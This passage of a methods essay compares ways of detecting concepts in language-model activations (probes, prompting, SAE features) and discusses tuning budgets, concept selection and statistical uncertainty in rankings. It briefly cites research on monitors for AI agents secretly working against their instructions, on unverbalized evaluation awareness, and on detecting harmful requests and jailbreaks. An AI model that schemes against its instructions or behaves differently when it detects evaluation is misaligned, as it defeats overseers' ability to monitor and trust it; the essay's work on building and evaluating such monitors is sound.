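Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this selection rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a thorough recent comparison of probes with prompting. Their detectors had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. They gave the prompted models the same prompt, which colleagues had supplied. They tried eight other prompts but saw no significant improvement, so they kept the original.

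Kramár and colleagues also tuned each probe's alarm threshold on validation data to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The prompted models had no threshold to tune because they return a decision and not a score.

| Detector | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
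| Probe that the researchers selected | 2.64% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |
| Linear probe averaged over tokens | 6.18% |

According to the paper's text, one probe outperforms all the language models, but no probe beats Flash or Pro in the full results table. The error bars are wide, so the order near the top is uncertain. If we take the numbers at face value, Flash beat the selected probe after a much smaller search, so a larger search over prompts wouldn't reverse that result. Flash Lite lost to the probe, possibly in part because the probe had a larger search.

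The comparisons so far measure tuning effort by the number of candidates. Measuring it by compute changes the comparison greatly, because Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model. Scoring the validation texts with nine prompts therefore takes far more compute than scoring them with 100 probes, not counting the compute used to train the probes.

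The study also shows that the number of configurations tried is a poor measure of tuning effort, since a hundred seeds of one probe design count as a hundred configurations but explore very little. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, and by 0.3 points for the median design. Changing the design had a much larger effect. With the median seed for each, the best design had an error of 2.5 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the averaged linear probe.

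Kramár and colleagues matched the budgets when they compared probes with each other. They estimated how often the best of 100 seeds of one design would beat the best of 100 seeds of another. Their selected probe beat an ordinary attention probe more than 99.6 percent of the time. Against a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, it won 51 percent of the time, roughly a tie. But the matched budgets don't include AlphaEvolve's search through candidate designs or the time the researchers spent inventing their own.

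#### How much searching a prompt needs

Kramár and colleagues gained nothing from trying eight extra prompts, but trying more prompts helped considerably in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). That paper tests prompted monitors that look for AI agents secretly working against their instructions. In a pilot with the model Kimi K2.6, a sweep of 15 prompts raised partial AUROC, which covers only part of the range of false-alarm rates, by 0.19 over an untuned prompt. The researchers then tried three rounds of refinement by hand with five candidates each, an automatic prompt optimiser, and fine-tuning of the monitor. None of these significantly improved the result further, though the pilot used only one model and one training set.

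The two results are compatible if the prompt that Kramár and colleagues got from their coworkers was already good. In that case, the tuning effort for prompting went beyond the nine prompts, because some of it took place before the study began.

A very short prompt can be an especially weak starting point. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts with prompts that contain an instruction. On a film-review task, a Llama 3.1 model gave the answer "positive" an average value of 0.019 with the minimal prompt and 0.298 with the instruction. A detector that takes its score from the model's internal values for "Yes" and "No" could also be sensitive to whether the prompt contains an instruction.

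The search method matters as well as the number of prompts. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares six automatic optimisers on seven benchmarks, none of them about concept detection. The average score was 59.0 without search and between 59.8 and 63.5 with search, depending on the optimiser. Searching sometimes lowered the score on individual benchmarks. For example, MIPROv2 reduced the score on a programming benchmark from 76.5 to 74.5.

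So "we tuned the prompt" could mean anything from no gain to a large one. Trying 10 to 20 clearly different prompts and choosing the best on the same validation labels that the probe uses looks like a reasonable minimum. Neither AxBench nor Kramár and colleagues' study gave prompts and probes the same tuning budget, so we don't know how doing so would change their ranking.

### The quiver-of-arrows test

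The quiver-of-arrows test avoids part of this problem. It uses validation data to pick the best method from a pool, once without the new method and once with it, and compares the two test scores. The new method's added value is the average difference across all datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the ten settings per method systematically for the simpler classifiers and randomly for the decision trees and the neural network, which have too many combinations of settings to try them all.

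Under standard conditions, adding the SAE probes did not change which method was chosen on 99 of the 113 datasets, so test scores there stayed the same. The slight fall in the average test score therefore comes entirely from the other 14 datasets, where an SAE probe scored best on the validation data. When training data were scarce or unbalanced, SAE probes were chosen on up to 40 datasets, still without a meaningful gain on average.

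#### How an extra candidate can hurt

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that adding several SAE probes increases the chance of selecting one that overfits and does not generalise to the test data.

Trying more new probes raises the chance that a worse one is selected by luck, and a rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. The validation set was 20 percent of the 1,024 training examples, or about 205. At an AUROC of 0.93, the standard error on a set of that size is about 0.019. Suppose that the best existing method has a true AUROC of 0.93, each new probe has 0.92, and the errors in any two methods' validation scores have a correlation of 0.9. A single new probe would then be selected by luck about 12 percent of the time. With six new probes, one of them would be selected about 36 percent of the time. The larger number of probes alone would raise the expected loss in test AUROC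 from 0.001 to nearly 0.004.

The six in this example match the number of SAE probes in the main experiments. A cleaner test of added value would choose one SAE probe using separate data and add only that one. But the selection effect doesn't explain the negative result, because the SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression in the direct comparison.

The test also needs validation data that resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore didn't use it when they flipped labels at random, which also corrupted the validation labels, or when they tested on shifted texts such as translations. In both cases they chose one SAE probe in advance and compared it with logistic regression.

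#### Added value and average rank

A method's ranking by average score can differ greatly from how much it adds to a pool of methods. Suppose the existing method scores 0.90 on each of three datasets, new method Q scores 0.89 on all three, and new method R scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60. Q has a much higher average than R, 0.89 compared with 0.72. But if we use validation data to choose a method for each dataset, and always choose the best one, adding Q to the pool gains nothing because we never choose it. Adding R raises the pool's average from 0.90 to 0.917 because we choose it for the first dataset.

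The second comparison is relevant to a practitioner with enough labels to choose a method for each task. Someone who needs one detector for hundreds of concepts, with no time to choose among methods, would find the first more relevant, and R would be a very poor choice for them.

Added value also depends on what is already in the pool. If two new methods succeed on the same datasets, either one adds value alone but adds little once the other is in the pool. The SAE probes lost much of their apparent value when the baseline got better pooling, even though the probes hadn't changed. The test also ignores the resources a method uses, so a method that matches the best score with a thousandth of the resources adds nothing by this measure.

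### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers have to hold other choices constant to learn why one method beats another, because neither the curve nor the quiver explains it. In their October 2026 survey of SAE research, Lamsiyah and colleagues call for studies that fix the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget, and then vary the pooling rule, feature selection, task adaptation and classifier capacity. They proposed this after failing to trace the disagreement over SAE classifiers to any single cause. For detecting a known concept, they advise starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe.

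A small version of the design would test raw activations and SAE features with each of three pooling rules (last token, maximum and attention) and two classifiers, for a total of 12 combinations. With ten settings for each combination, every dataset would need only 120 short training runs. If SAE features won under every pooling rule, pooling couldn't explain their advantage, but if they won only when the raw activations used the last token, it probably would.

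Lamsiyah and colleagues don't specify the unit for the tuning budget. Ten settings per combination would be sensible, because all 12 combinations are classifiers trained on stored numbers and their runs take roughly the same compute. Adding prompting would again make the units incompatible, and the researchers would then have to report at least the number of configurations and the compute.

Fixing the layer is more debatable than fixing the labels. It prevents a difference in depth from being mistaken for a difference between methods, but the fixed layer may suit one method better than another, as Till objected about layer 20. Repeating the experiment at several layers would address this objection while keeping the layer the same within each comparison. If the aim is to find the best detector for practical use, it makes more sense to treat the layer as one of the settings and count every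 layer tried against the method's tuning budget.

A good control for tuning effort is to run the same search on something that shouldn't work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this for probes that predict from a model's activations whether it will produce a certain marker. The researchers chose a layer for each probe, then repeated the selection for 12 neutral directions. The neutral directions' scores indicate how much of a probe's AUROC could come from the layer search alone.

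The same study presents five readouts each for probes, activation oracles and a third method called J-Lens, but the researchers selected them unequally. They chose the probes' layers using a different set of labels. For the other two methods, they took the five readouts with the highest median AUROC across the benchmarks in the same condition as the reported results. This favours activation oracles and J-Lens, although using one selection for all the benchmarks limits the advantage.

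## How the choice of concepts changes the order of methods

Even if every method gets a suitable layer and a fair amount of tuning, the ranking depends on which concepts the researchers test. Most comparisons average AUROC over a list of concepts, so a method scores higher when the list contains more of the concepts it detects well.

Suppose a list contains two kinds of concept. Word-level concepts, such as mentions of credit cards, show up in a few characteristic words. Contextual concepts, such as sarcasm, depend on how the words fit together. An invented method A scores 0.97 on word-level concepts and 0.80 on contextual ones, while method B scores 0.93 and 0.90. If a share $w$ of the list is word-level, their averages are

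$$A = 0.80 + 0.17w, \qquad B = 0.90 + 0.03w .$$

A leads only if $0.14w$ exceeds 0.10, so more than about 71 percent of the concepts have to be word-level. On a list with 90 percent, A leads by 0.953 to 0.927. On a list with 50 percent, B leads by 0.915 to 0.885, although neither method has changed. In general, with $g_w$ for A's lead on word-level concepts and $g_c$ for B's lead on contextual ones, the tipping point is

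$$w^* = \frac{g_c}{g_c + g_w} .$$

If A's lead on word-level concepts were only 0.01, it would need a list with more than 91 percent of them.

### Where the concept lists come from

The AxBench concepts come from machine-written descriptions of SAE features, most of them by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues collected the descriptions in November 2024 from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, and sampled 500 for each site. Typical examples are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "layout attributes in a UI design context". Some are so vague that they would fit almost any text, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

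Wu and colleagues say that these descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. This is probably because a shared word is the easiest pattern for the describing model to detect in the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

This source helps SAE features because the dictionary should contain something related to every concept. It also hurts them because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts from the description alone, without checking whether the feature was active on them, so an SAE feature can only do well if its description is accurate. DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 are instead trained on texts written in the same way as the test texts.

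The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues cover a wider range of concepts. They had originally collected the datasets for other purposes and discarded some. By a count of their list, 21 of the 113 concern a two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". A single SAE feature should work well on these if the dictionary has one for the phrase. Eight others come from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes logical entailment. A dense probe should work well on these because it can add up many weak signs that two sentences are related.

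Many of the remaining datasets test for facts that the text doesn't state. In one, the whole text is an athlete's name, and the detector has to tell whether the athlete plays basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni). Counting words would be almost useless here, because few of the test names would have appeared in training. A detector that reads activations can use what the language model has learned about the athlete. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test bag of words, but it would probably rank much lower on these datasets than it does on AxBench.

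Safety studies usually choose a handful of behaviours that developers want to catch. Bajwa and Poesio tested deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and Kramár and colleagues tested requests for help with cyberattacks. Deception and sycophancy have little vocabulary of their own, since a deceptive answer can use the same words as an honest one. This favours methods that can combine many clues and puts word counting at a disadvantage. Single SAE features are also at a disadvantage, because a dictionary learned without labels may have no entry that matches the developer's definition. With so few behaviours, each one strongly affects the ranking, and in Bajwa and Poesio's study the best method varied by behaviour.

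*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order of methods differs between two concept lists. The task is to name the concept behind a direction, not to detect it in a text. Each method produces text from the direction, and a language model then picks the concept from ten candidates. One method, a MAEM, is a language model trained to write text that strongly activates the direction. Another, a natural-language autoencoder, describes the direction in words. The simplest baseline steers a model with the direction and lets it write.

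| Source of the text | 334 AxBench text concepts | 119 persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 0.958 | 0.837 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.928 | 0.857 |
| Model steered with the direction | 0.856 | 0.868 |

The steered model ranks last of the three on the AxBench concepts but first on the persona behaviours. The gaps on the persona behaviours are too small to establish an order, but the MAEM's lead of 0.102 over the steered model clearly doesn't carry over to them. The concepts may not be the only cause, because the directions for the AxBench concepts were differences in means, while those for the persona behaviours came from an optimisation procedure.

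### What vocabulary and genre give away

The best evidence that many AxBench concepts are word-level is that the bag-of-words classifier averages 0.914 over the four sites. At layer 20 of the 2B model it scores 0.931, ahead of both prompting and SAE-A. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to try not to copy words from the concept's description, so the classifier isn't just matching the description. But a text about rental services will still tend to contain words like "lease" and "deposit".

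Some of the classifier's 0.914 may come from cues unrelated to the concepts. Besides recognising which model wrote a text, the classifier can use the text's genre. Wu and colleagues drew the instructions for a concept's positive texts from that concept's genre (text, code or mathematics), but for the ordinary negatives they drew 70 percent of the instructions from text and 15 percent each from code and mathematics.

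Consider a detector that recognises only the genre. For a code concept, it ranks every positive above the 85 percent of negatives that aren't code and ties with the other 15 percent, so its AUROC is

$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.925 .$$

The detector gets the same score for a mathematics concept and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 for a text concept. On the list for layer 20 of the 9B model, where 66.8 percent of the concepts are about text, its average would be 0.74. Wu and colleagues didn't run such a detector, so these figures are calculated from their sampling rules, leaving out the hard negatives. The SAE feature chosen by its description scores 0.631 at that layer, well below 0.74.

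The hard negatives are meant to stop detectors from relying on vocabulary, and a detector that only counts words should often fail on them. GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated meaning of each word, and writes a text that uses the word in that sense. For a concept about banking, a hard negative could mention the bank of a river.

There are only about four hard negatives per concept, however, so they have little effect on the average. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 against the 36 ordinary negatives and is reduced to guessing on four hard ones. Its overall AUROC is still

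$$\frac{36 \times 0.95 + 4 \times 0.5}{40} = 0.905 .$$

### Why the described SAE feature does so badly

Choosing the SAE feature with the training labels instead of by its description raises the SAE's AxBench average from 0.695 to 0.917. This closes 90 percent of the gap to DiffMean and moves the SAE from the bottom group of the table to the top group. Both scores use the same dictionary, so the lower score can't be due to a lack of useful features. Wu and colleagues attribute it at least partly to the limits of automatic descriptions.

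A feature that never fires on a negative example can still score this badly. If it misses 60 percent of the positives, those positives tie with the negatives at zero, and its AUROC is about 0.70. This would happen if the description is broader than the feature, for example if a feature for one kind of rental equipment has a description that covers all rental services.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that the descriptions contain enough information to find a good direction. They trained a language model to turn a concept's description into a ReFT-r1 direction, then tested it on concepts it hadn't seen. The directions for these new concepts, made without any example texts, scored 0.945 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.965 at layer 20 of the 9B model. The SAE features with the same descriptions scored 0.755 and 0.631. The descriptions match the test texts well because GPT-4o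 mini wrote the texts from them, but they match the features much less well.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with a clearly wrong description. It identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for an Italy feature would have missed it, but a search with labelled examples finds it easily.

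#### How reliable the descriptions are

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features from Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences, changing the language while keeping the meaning. Karne selected features whose descriptions were about content and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At layer 53, these features were inactive on 7.3 percent of English rewordings but 30.1 percent of Serbian translations.

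Karne then examined 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. In 92 percent of them, the description at least partly fitted the feature's most active examples. But the described concept appeared in only 58 percent of the missed sentences, or 42 percent excluding partial matches.

The misses therefore have two explanations. When the concept was present, the feature failed to detect it in Serbian. When the concept was absent, the feature had still been active on the English and Russian versions of the sentence, so it must also respond to something the description leaves out. In a benchmark, both problems would lower the AUROC, the first by giving positives a score of zero and the second by giving some negatives a high score.

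Karne looked only at misses, so the 58 percent is not an estimate of how often descriptions are right in general. Karne was also the only annotator and could see which layer and script each case came from. With 60 cases, the figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

The feature for "mentions of living rooms" shows the same dependence on language. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A more accurate description would have mentioned English. The feature would rank near the top on English texts but not on French ones.

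#### What the label-selected feature detects

The 0.917 also needs caution because choosing a feature with labels finds the one that best separates the training texts, which isn't necessarily the one for the concept. For a concept about C++ syntax, a general feature for programming code could reach about 0.925 from genre alone. The steering results are a hint that this may be happening. Steering with the feature chosen with labels scored 0.157 on average, slightly below the 0.165 for the feature chosen by its description. It should have scored higher if labels usually led to a better feature for the concept.

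Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports similar results for a much simpler kind of dictionary. The method goes through a stream of activations once. An activation close enough to an existing exemplar joins that exemplar's region, and any other activation becomes the exemplar of a new region. Building the dictionary takes about a thousandth of the tokens used to train a comparable SAE and requires no concept labels. Rumbelow then used the AxBench training labels to choose one region per concept, just as SAE-A chooses one feature.

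At layer 20 of the 2B model, the best version of Rumbelow's dictionary scored 0.937, while SAE-A scored 0.911 and DiffMean and the linear probe scored 0.946. SAE-A is the right comparison, rather than the feature chosen by its description (0.755), because SAE-A and Rumbelow's dictionary use the same labels to choose an entry. Rumbelow picked the best of ten versions by test score, but over 500 concepts this raises the score by at most about 0.003.

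A coarser version of the dictionary, with only 226 regions, still scored 0.889 on AxBench. There were 500 concepts, so at least 274 had to reuse a region already assigned to another. Some of these concepts may be near-duplicates, but a region shared by several concepts is unlikely to be specific to each. A method can apparently do well on most of AxBench by detecting only the general topic or genre. The finer dictionary's 0.937 is also only 0.006 above bag of words, so the benchmark leaves little room to show that a method detects more than vocabulary.

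Which SAE score to use depends on whether the user has labelled texts. For a user who knows only the concept's name, the relevant score is 0.695, 0.234 below the 0.929 of prompting, which also needs no examples. For a user with 144 labelled texts, the relevant score is 0.917, 0.025 below DiffMean's 0.942.

### Verdicts from one dataset or ten concepts

When a study tests a single concept, its ranking of methods can depend on which concept it uses. In the last-token comparison, SAE probes won on only one of 46 datasets, but a researcher who tested only that dataset would report that SAE probes are better. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that testing a single dataset may be one reason why Bricken and colleagues found a slight SAE advantage on bioweapons prompts, but they couldn't check because they had no access to that data.

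An SAE win is much easier to find when the baseline is unequal. Pooled SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on nine datasets, so a researcher who picked three datasets at random and reported only the most favourable result would report an SAE win about 49 percent of the time.

The ranking can change within one dataset, depending on which labels define the concept. CoLA is a collection of linguists' example sentences, each labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of these sentences, and their majority judgment differed from the original label on 25 percent. They then used the original labels to train a logistic regression on raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 features, and a classifier with one SAE feature.

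Measured against the majority's labels, the three methods had about the same accuracy. On the disputed sentences alone, the single feature did best, followed by the SAE probe and then logistic regression. This is probably because a classifier with one feature has little capacity to learn mistakes in its training labels. Since overall accuracy was similar, the single feature must have done worse than the others on the sentences where the labels agreed. Testing only the disputed sentences would therefore suggest that fewer features are better, although the full set shows no such advantage.

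#### Ten concepts from AxBench

Balasubramanian and Feizi compare methods on the ten concepts that AxBench provides for tuning at layer 31 of the 9B model. The AI agent's DiffMean direction scored 0.892, the activation oracle scored 0.877, and the SAE feature attached to each concept's description scored 0.704.

The paper treats this as a favourable setting for the SAE because the feature for each concept is known. But the full AxBench results at the same site suggest the opposite, since the described feature averaged 0.659 there and the label-selected one averaged 0.907. Balasubramanian and Feizi didn't test a label-selected feature, so their result doesn't show that the agent's direction is better than the best single feature in the dictionary.

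Using all 144 labelled texts to choose the SAE feature would also be unfair, because the agent used none of them. It wrote 25 sentences, in closely matched pairs with and without the concept, and built its direction from those. A fair comparison would use the SAE feature that best separates the same 25 sentences.

Testing on hard negatives alone also lowered the SAE feature's score by less than the oracle's (0.011 versus 0.121), so the SAE feature trailed the oracle by 0.063 instead of 0.173. The described features miss many positives, but they seem to rule out topically related texts almost as well as random ones.

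Ten concepts are also unlikely to have the same mix as the full list. Two of these ten (20 percent) are about mathematics, compared with 8.4 percent of the 500 at that site. An unlucky mix can reverse the order of the invented methods A and B. If 60 percent of all concepts are word-level, B is better overall, by 0.918 to 0.902. But a random draw of ten will contain eight or more word-level concepts about 17 percent of the time, and A will then come first, even if every score is exact.

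### Harmful intent as a test concept

If a method fails on one important concept, researchers can blame the method or the choice of concept. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, and a team at Google DeepMind disagreed about which was to blame after the team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a model.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind trained detectors on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They tested the detectors on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for its words. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect on these unfamiliar prompts. SAE probes with several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar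 ones. The team had expected the reverse, because they thought a probe with few features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

Marks argued that this result is weak evidence about SAEs, because even a perfect SAE, which split every activation into concepts that people can understand, might not give better classifiers than a dense probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect this. The failure would then count against the choice of task, or against interpretability methods more widely. A fairer test would let a person read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use.

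Neel Nanda, a member of the team, replied that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they have to be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is such a task. He would have accepted a small deficit, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. This could be because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

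A commenter on the team's post suggested a third possibility, that the SAE might have correctly found the model's own concept, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then score higher because it learned the benchmark's definition, even though the SAE feature described the model better. The commenter proposed testing whether the feature predicts what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

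The team's other results suggest that the SAEs were at least part of the problem, though they don't show that a perfect SAE would have performed best. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations made single features noticeably better at detecting harmful intent, which wouldn't have happened if the task had been the only problem. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

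The team's negative result is somewhat stronger because they chose the concept by looking for a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. However, they later became less sure of the reasoning behind that choice.

Only Kantamneni and colleagues have tried Marks's proposal, and only in part, by using o1 to pick features by their descriptions. The gains on two of the three tasks were much smaller than the losses from the shift in texts. The approach also depends on the descriptions being right, which Karne's results give reason to doubt.

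The dispute makes no practical difference to someone who needs to detect harmful intent, because the linear probe worked better whatever the reason. But harmful intent is only one concept, so supporting a general claim about SAEs requires combining this result with results on many others.

### How to select concepts

Researchers should first state the population, the full set of concepts they want to draw conclusions about. For AxBench, the population is the set of feature descriptions that Wu and colleagues collected. A method's good average score on AxBench supports a claim about concepts of that kind, but not about everything a developer might want to detect. A company that moderates content could instead use every category in its written policy as the population.

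Researchers should then sample concepts from the population at random, so that nobody's expectations about the methods influence the list. Some concepts will be unusable, for instance because two people can't agree on which texts contain them. Researchers should set the rule for excluding these before scoring any method, and drop each excluded concept for all methods. Dropping the concepts for which an SAE has no good feature would raise the SAE's average without making it any better at detecting concepts.

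Random sampling alone can still produce an unlucky mix, which stratifying prevents. Researchers divide the population into types, called strata, and sample from each one separately. With $W_h$ for the share of the population in stratum $h$ and $\bar{S}_h$ for a method's average score there, the overall score is

$$\bar{S} = \sum_h W_h \, \bar{S}_h .$$

In the invented population, where 60 percent of concepts are word-level, a sample of six word-level and four contextual concepts always puts B first. Researchers can also sample five of each to learn more about the contextual ones, as long as they still weight the word-level average by 0.6 and the contextual average by 0.4. The weighted scores are 0.902 for A and 0.918 for B. A plain average of the ten concepts would give 0.885 and 0.915, nearly doubling B's lead.

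Classifying concepts as word-level also requires a rule. One option is to train a bag-of-words classifier for each concept and test it against negatives that share the concept's genre and related vocabulary. A concept counts as word-level if the classifier scores above a set threshold, such as 0.90. This step should use separate texts from the final test, because otherwise a lucky score for the bag-of-words classifier would affect both how the concept is classified and the results. Publishing each method's average for every stratum lets readers apply their own weights. A reader whose concepts are mostly contextual could then choose B even if the published list puts A first.

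Researchers should fix the list, the strata and the weights before they see any test scores, and publish them with the random seed used for sampling. They should also leave concepts used for tuning out of the final list, whereas AxBench kept its ten in. If a safety team cares about only three behaviours, it should test all three and report each result separately, since an average could hide that a different detector works best for each.

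## Uncertainty in a ranking, and what to report

With other test texts, other concepts, another random seed or another reasonable layer rule, the averages behind a published ranking would have been different, and some methods might have changed places. Researchers can estimate how likely this is, but they have to treat each source of variation separately, because more data of one kind may not reduce the noise from another.

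### Where the variation comes from

Because the test texts are a sample, the AUROC for one AxBench concept has a standard error of about 0.038. Bajwa and Poesio account for this source of uncertainty by giving each AUROC a bootstrap interval. To compute one, researchers draw many new test sets of the same size from the original, allowing repeated texts, and recompute the AUROC on each. The interval estimates how much a deception score might change on similar texts about deception, but not how well the detector would do on a fourth behaviour.

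The concepts are also a sample, and a method can lead on one and trail on another. Training adds variation through random starting points and the order of examples. The last source of uncertainty is the researchers' own choices, such as the layer rule. These aren't random draws, so they have no standard error, and the best way to study them is to try the alternatives.

Benchmarks of AI agents already separate some of these sources of uncertainty. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents five times on each of about 100 tasks, and gives one interval for the choice of tasks and another for differences between runs. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tests agents on tuning machine-learning models. Some of its agents ran only once, so their intervals cover the choice of tasks but not the variation between runs.

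For the average difference between two detection methods, the random sources combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_t^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} .$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $\sigma_c$ is how much the true difference varies between concepts, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise from the test texts of one concept. The last term accounts for random variation in training that all the concepts share, and $S$ is the number of independent training runs.

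SAEs are the clearest case of seed noise shared across concepts. Researchers train a dictionary once and use it for every concept, so testing more concepts doesn't average out the effect of the seed. It does for linear probes, because researchers train a separate probe for each concept. DiffMean has no seed, although a different set of training texts would give a slightly different direction.

The calculations here and below assume that the observed differences between the two methods on single concepts have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the two methods' test errors have a correlation of 0.5, the test texts contribute a standard deviation of about 0.038 and true differences between concepts contribute about 0.070. Even unlimited test texts would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.070, which helps about as much as adding 30 percent more concepts.

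### Comparing two methods concept by concept

When two methods have scores on the same concepts, researchers should subtract one from the other for each concept and analyse the differences. With $\bar d$ for the average difference and $s_d$ for the standard deviation of the differences,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{C}}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{\text{SE}} .$$

A paired comparison takes the difference between two methods' scores on each concept, which removes the variation that comes from some concepts being harder for every method. For example, if each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across concepts and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.68, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 0.14, and researchers would need about three times as many concepts for the same precision.

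In the AxBench averages, DiffMean leads prompting by 0.013. Whether a gap of that size means anything depends on the number of concepts.

| | 10 concepts | 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.025 | 0.0036 |
| Gap of 0.013, in standard errors | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 95 percent interval for the difference | −0.044 to 0.070 | 0.006 to 0.020 |

The data are compatible with a substantial lead for either method when a study uses ten concepts, but the lead is clear with 500. A study would need about 300 concepts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.013, and more than 12,000 for a difference of 0.002.

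On Balasubramanian and Feizi's ten concepts, their agent's DiffMean direction beat the activation oracle by 0.015, which is only 0.6 standard errors under the same assumption. The direction's lead of 0.100 on hard negatives is more secure. With five hard negatives per concept, the difference for each concept would be noisier, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.11, but the lead would still be nearly three standard errors.

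Comparing ranks instead of scores doesn't avoid the problem. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmark tool for neural networks that process graphs, includes a threshold for how far apart two methods' average ranks must be to count as different. According to its documentation, ten tasks are rarely enough to establish small gaps. The Nemenyi test is a common way to set this threshold. When it is used to compare ten methods, the average ranks of two methods must differ by 4.3 places over ten concepts, or by 0.6 places over 500.

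#### Choosing a test

The *t* formula works well with hundreds of concepts, but a few extreme differences can distort it in a small sample. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses a sign-flip test, which assumes that if two methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

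The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, which limits the influence of extreme values. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) used it to compare two kinds of probe across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. When each probe could read only ten neurons (single components of the activation), a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions did significantly better than a linear probe under six of seven ways of choosing the neurons.

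Yet in one group of combinations the same probe did badly, sometimes worse than always guessing the most common label. A method that is significantly better overall can still be the wrong choice for a whole class of tasks. The test may also overstate the evidence, because the 156 combinations aren't independent: each language and attribute appears at three layers.

Testing many pairs of methods also makes false positives more likely. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5 percent level by chance. Holm's procedure corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applies it when comparing a probe with the model's own answer on 500 sentences, across twelve combinations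 of model and topic.

#### What the AxBench tests found

Wu and colleagues ran paired *t*-tests and found no significant difference between any two of the top three methods in the AxBench table (DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1), so the order of these three is unresolved.

The three methods still differ in performance at individual layers. ReFT-r1 leads DiffMean by 0.004, 0.019 and 0.011 at three of the sites and trails it by 0.052 at layer 31 of the 9B model, so the differences nearly cancel in the average. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error at one site would be 0.0045, and the gap at layer 31 would be more than 11 standard errors.

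The test also treats the four sites as fixed. If we treat them as a small sample of possible sites, the standard error of DiffMean's average lead over ReFT-r1 is 0.016, about seven times what it would be from 2,000 concepts alone. Four sites in two models are too few for a precise estimate. But adding concepts at the original four sites would do very little to help someone who plans to use a fifth layer.

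### Putting intervals on ranks

A bootstrap over concepts extends the paired comparison to the whole ranking:

1. Draw as many concepts as the benchmark contains, at random and allowing repeats.
2. Take every method's score on each drawn concept, so that the methods stay paired.
3. Average the scores and rank the methods.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often each method takes each rank.

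A method that leads by 0.013 on ten concepts finishes ahead in about 70 percent of the resamples. With the same lead on 500 concepts, it finishes ahead in more than 99.9 percent. If the benchmark has strata, each resample should keep the number of concepts in each stratum fixed, as *AgentHPOBench* does with its research categories. If researchers chose one layer by averaging over the concepts, each resample should redo that choice.

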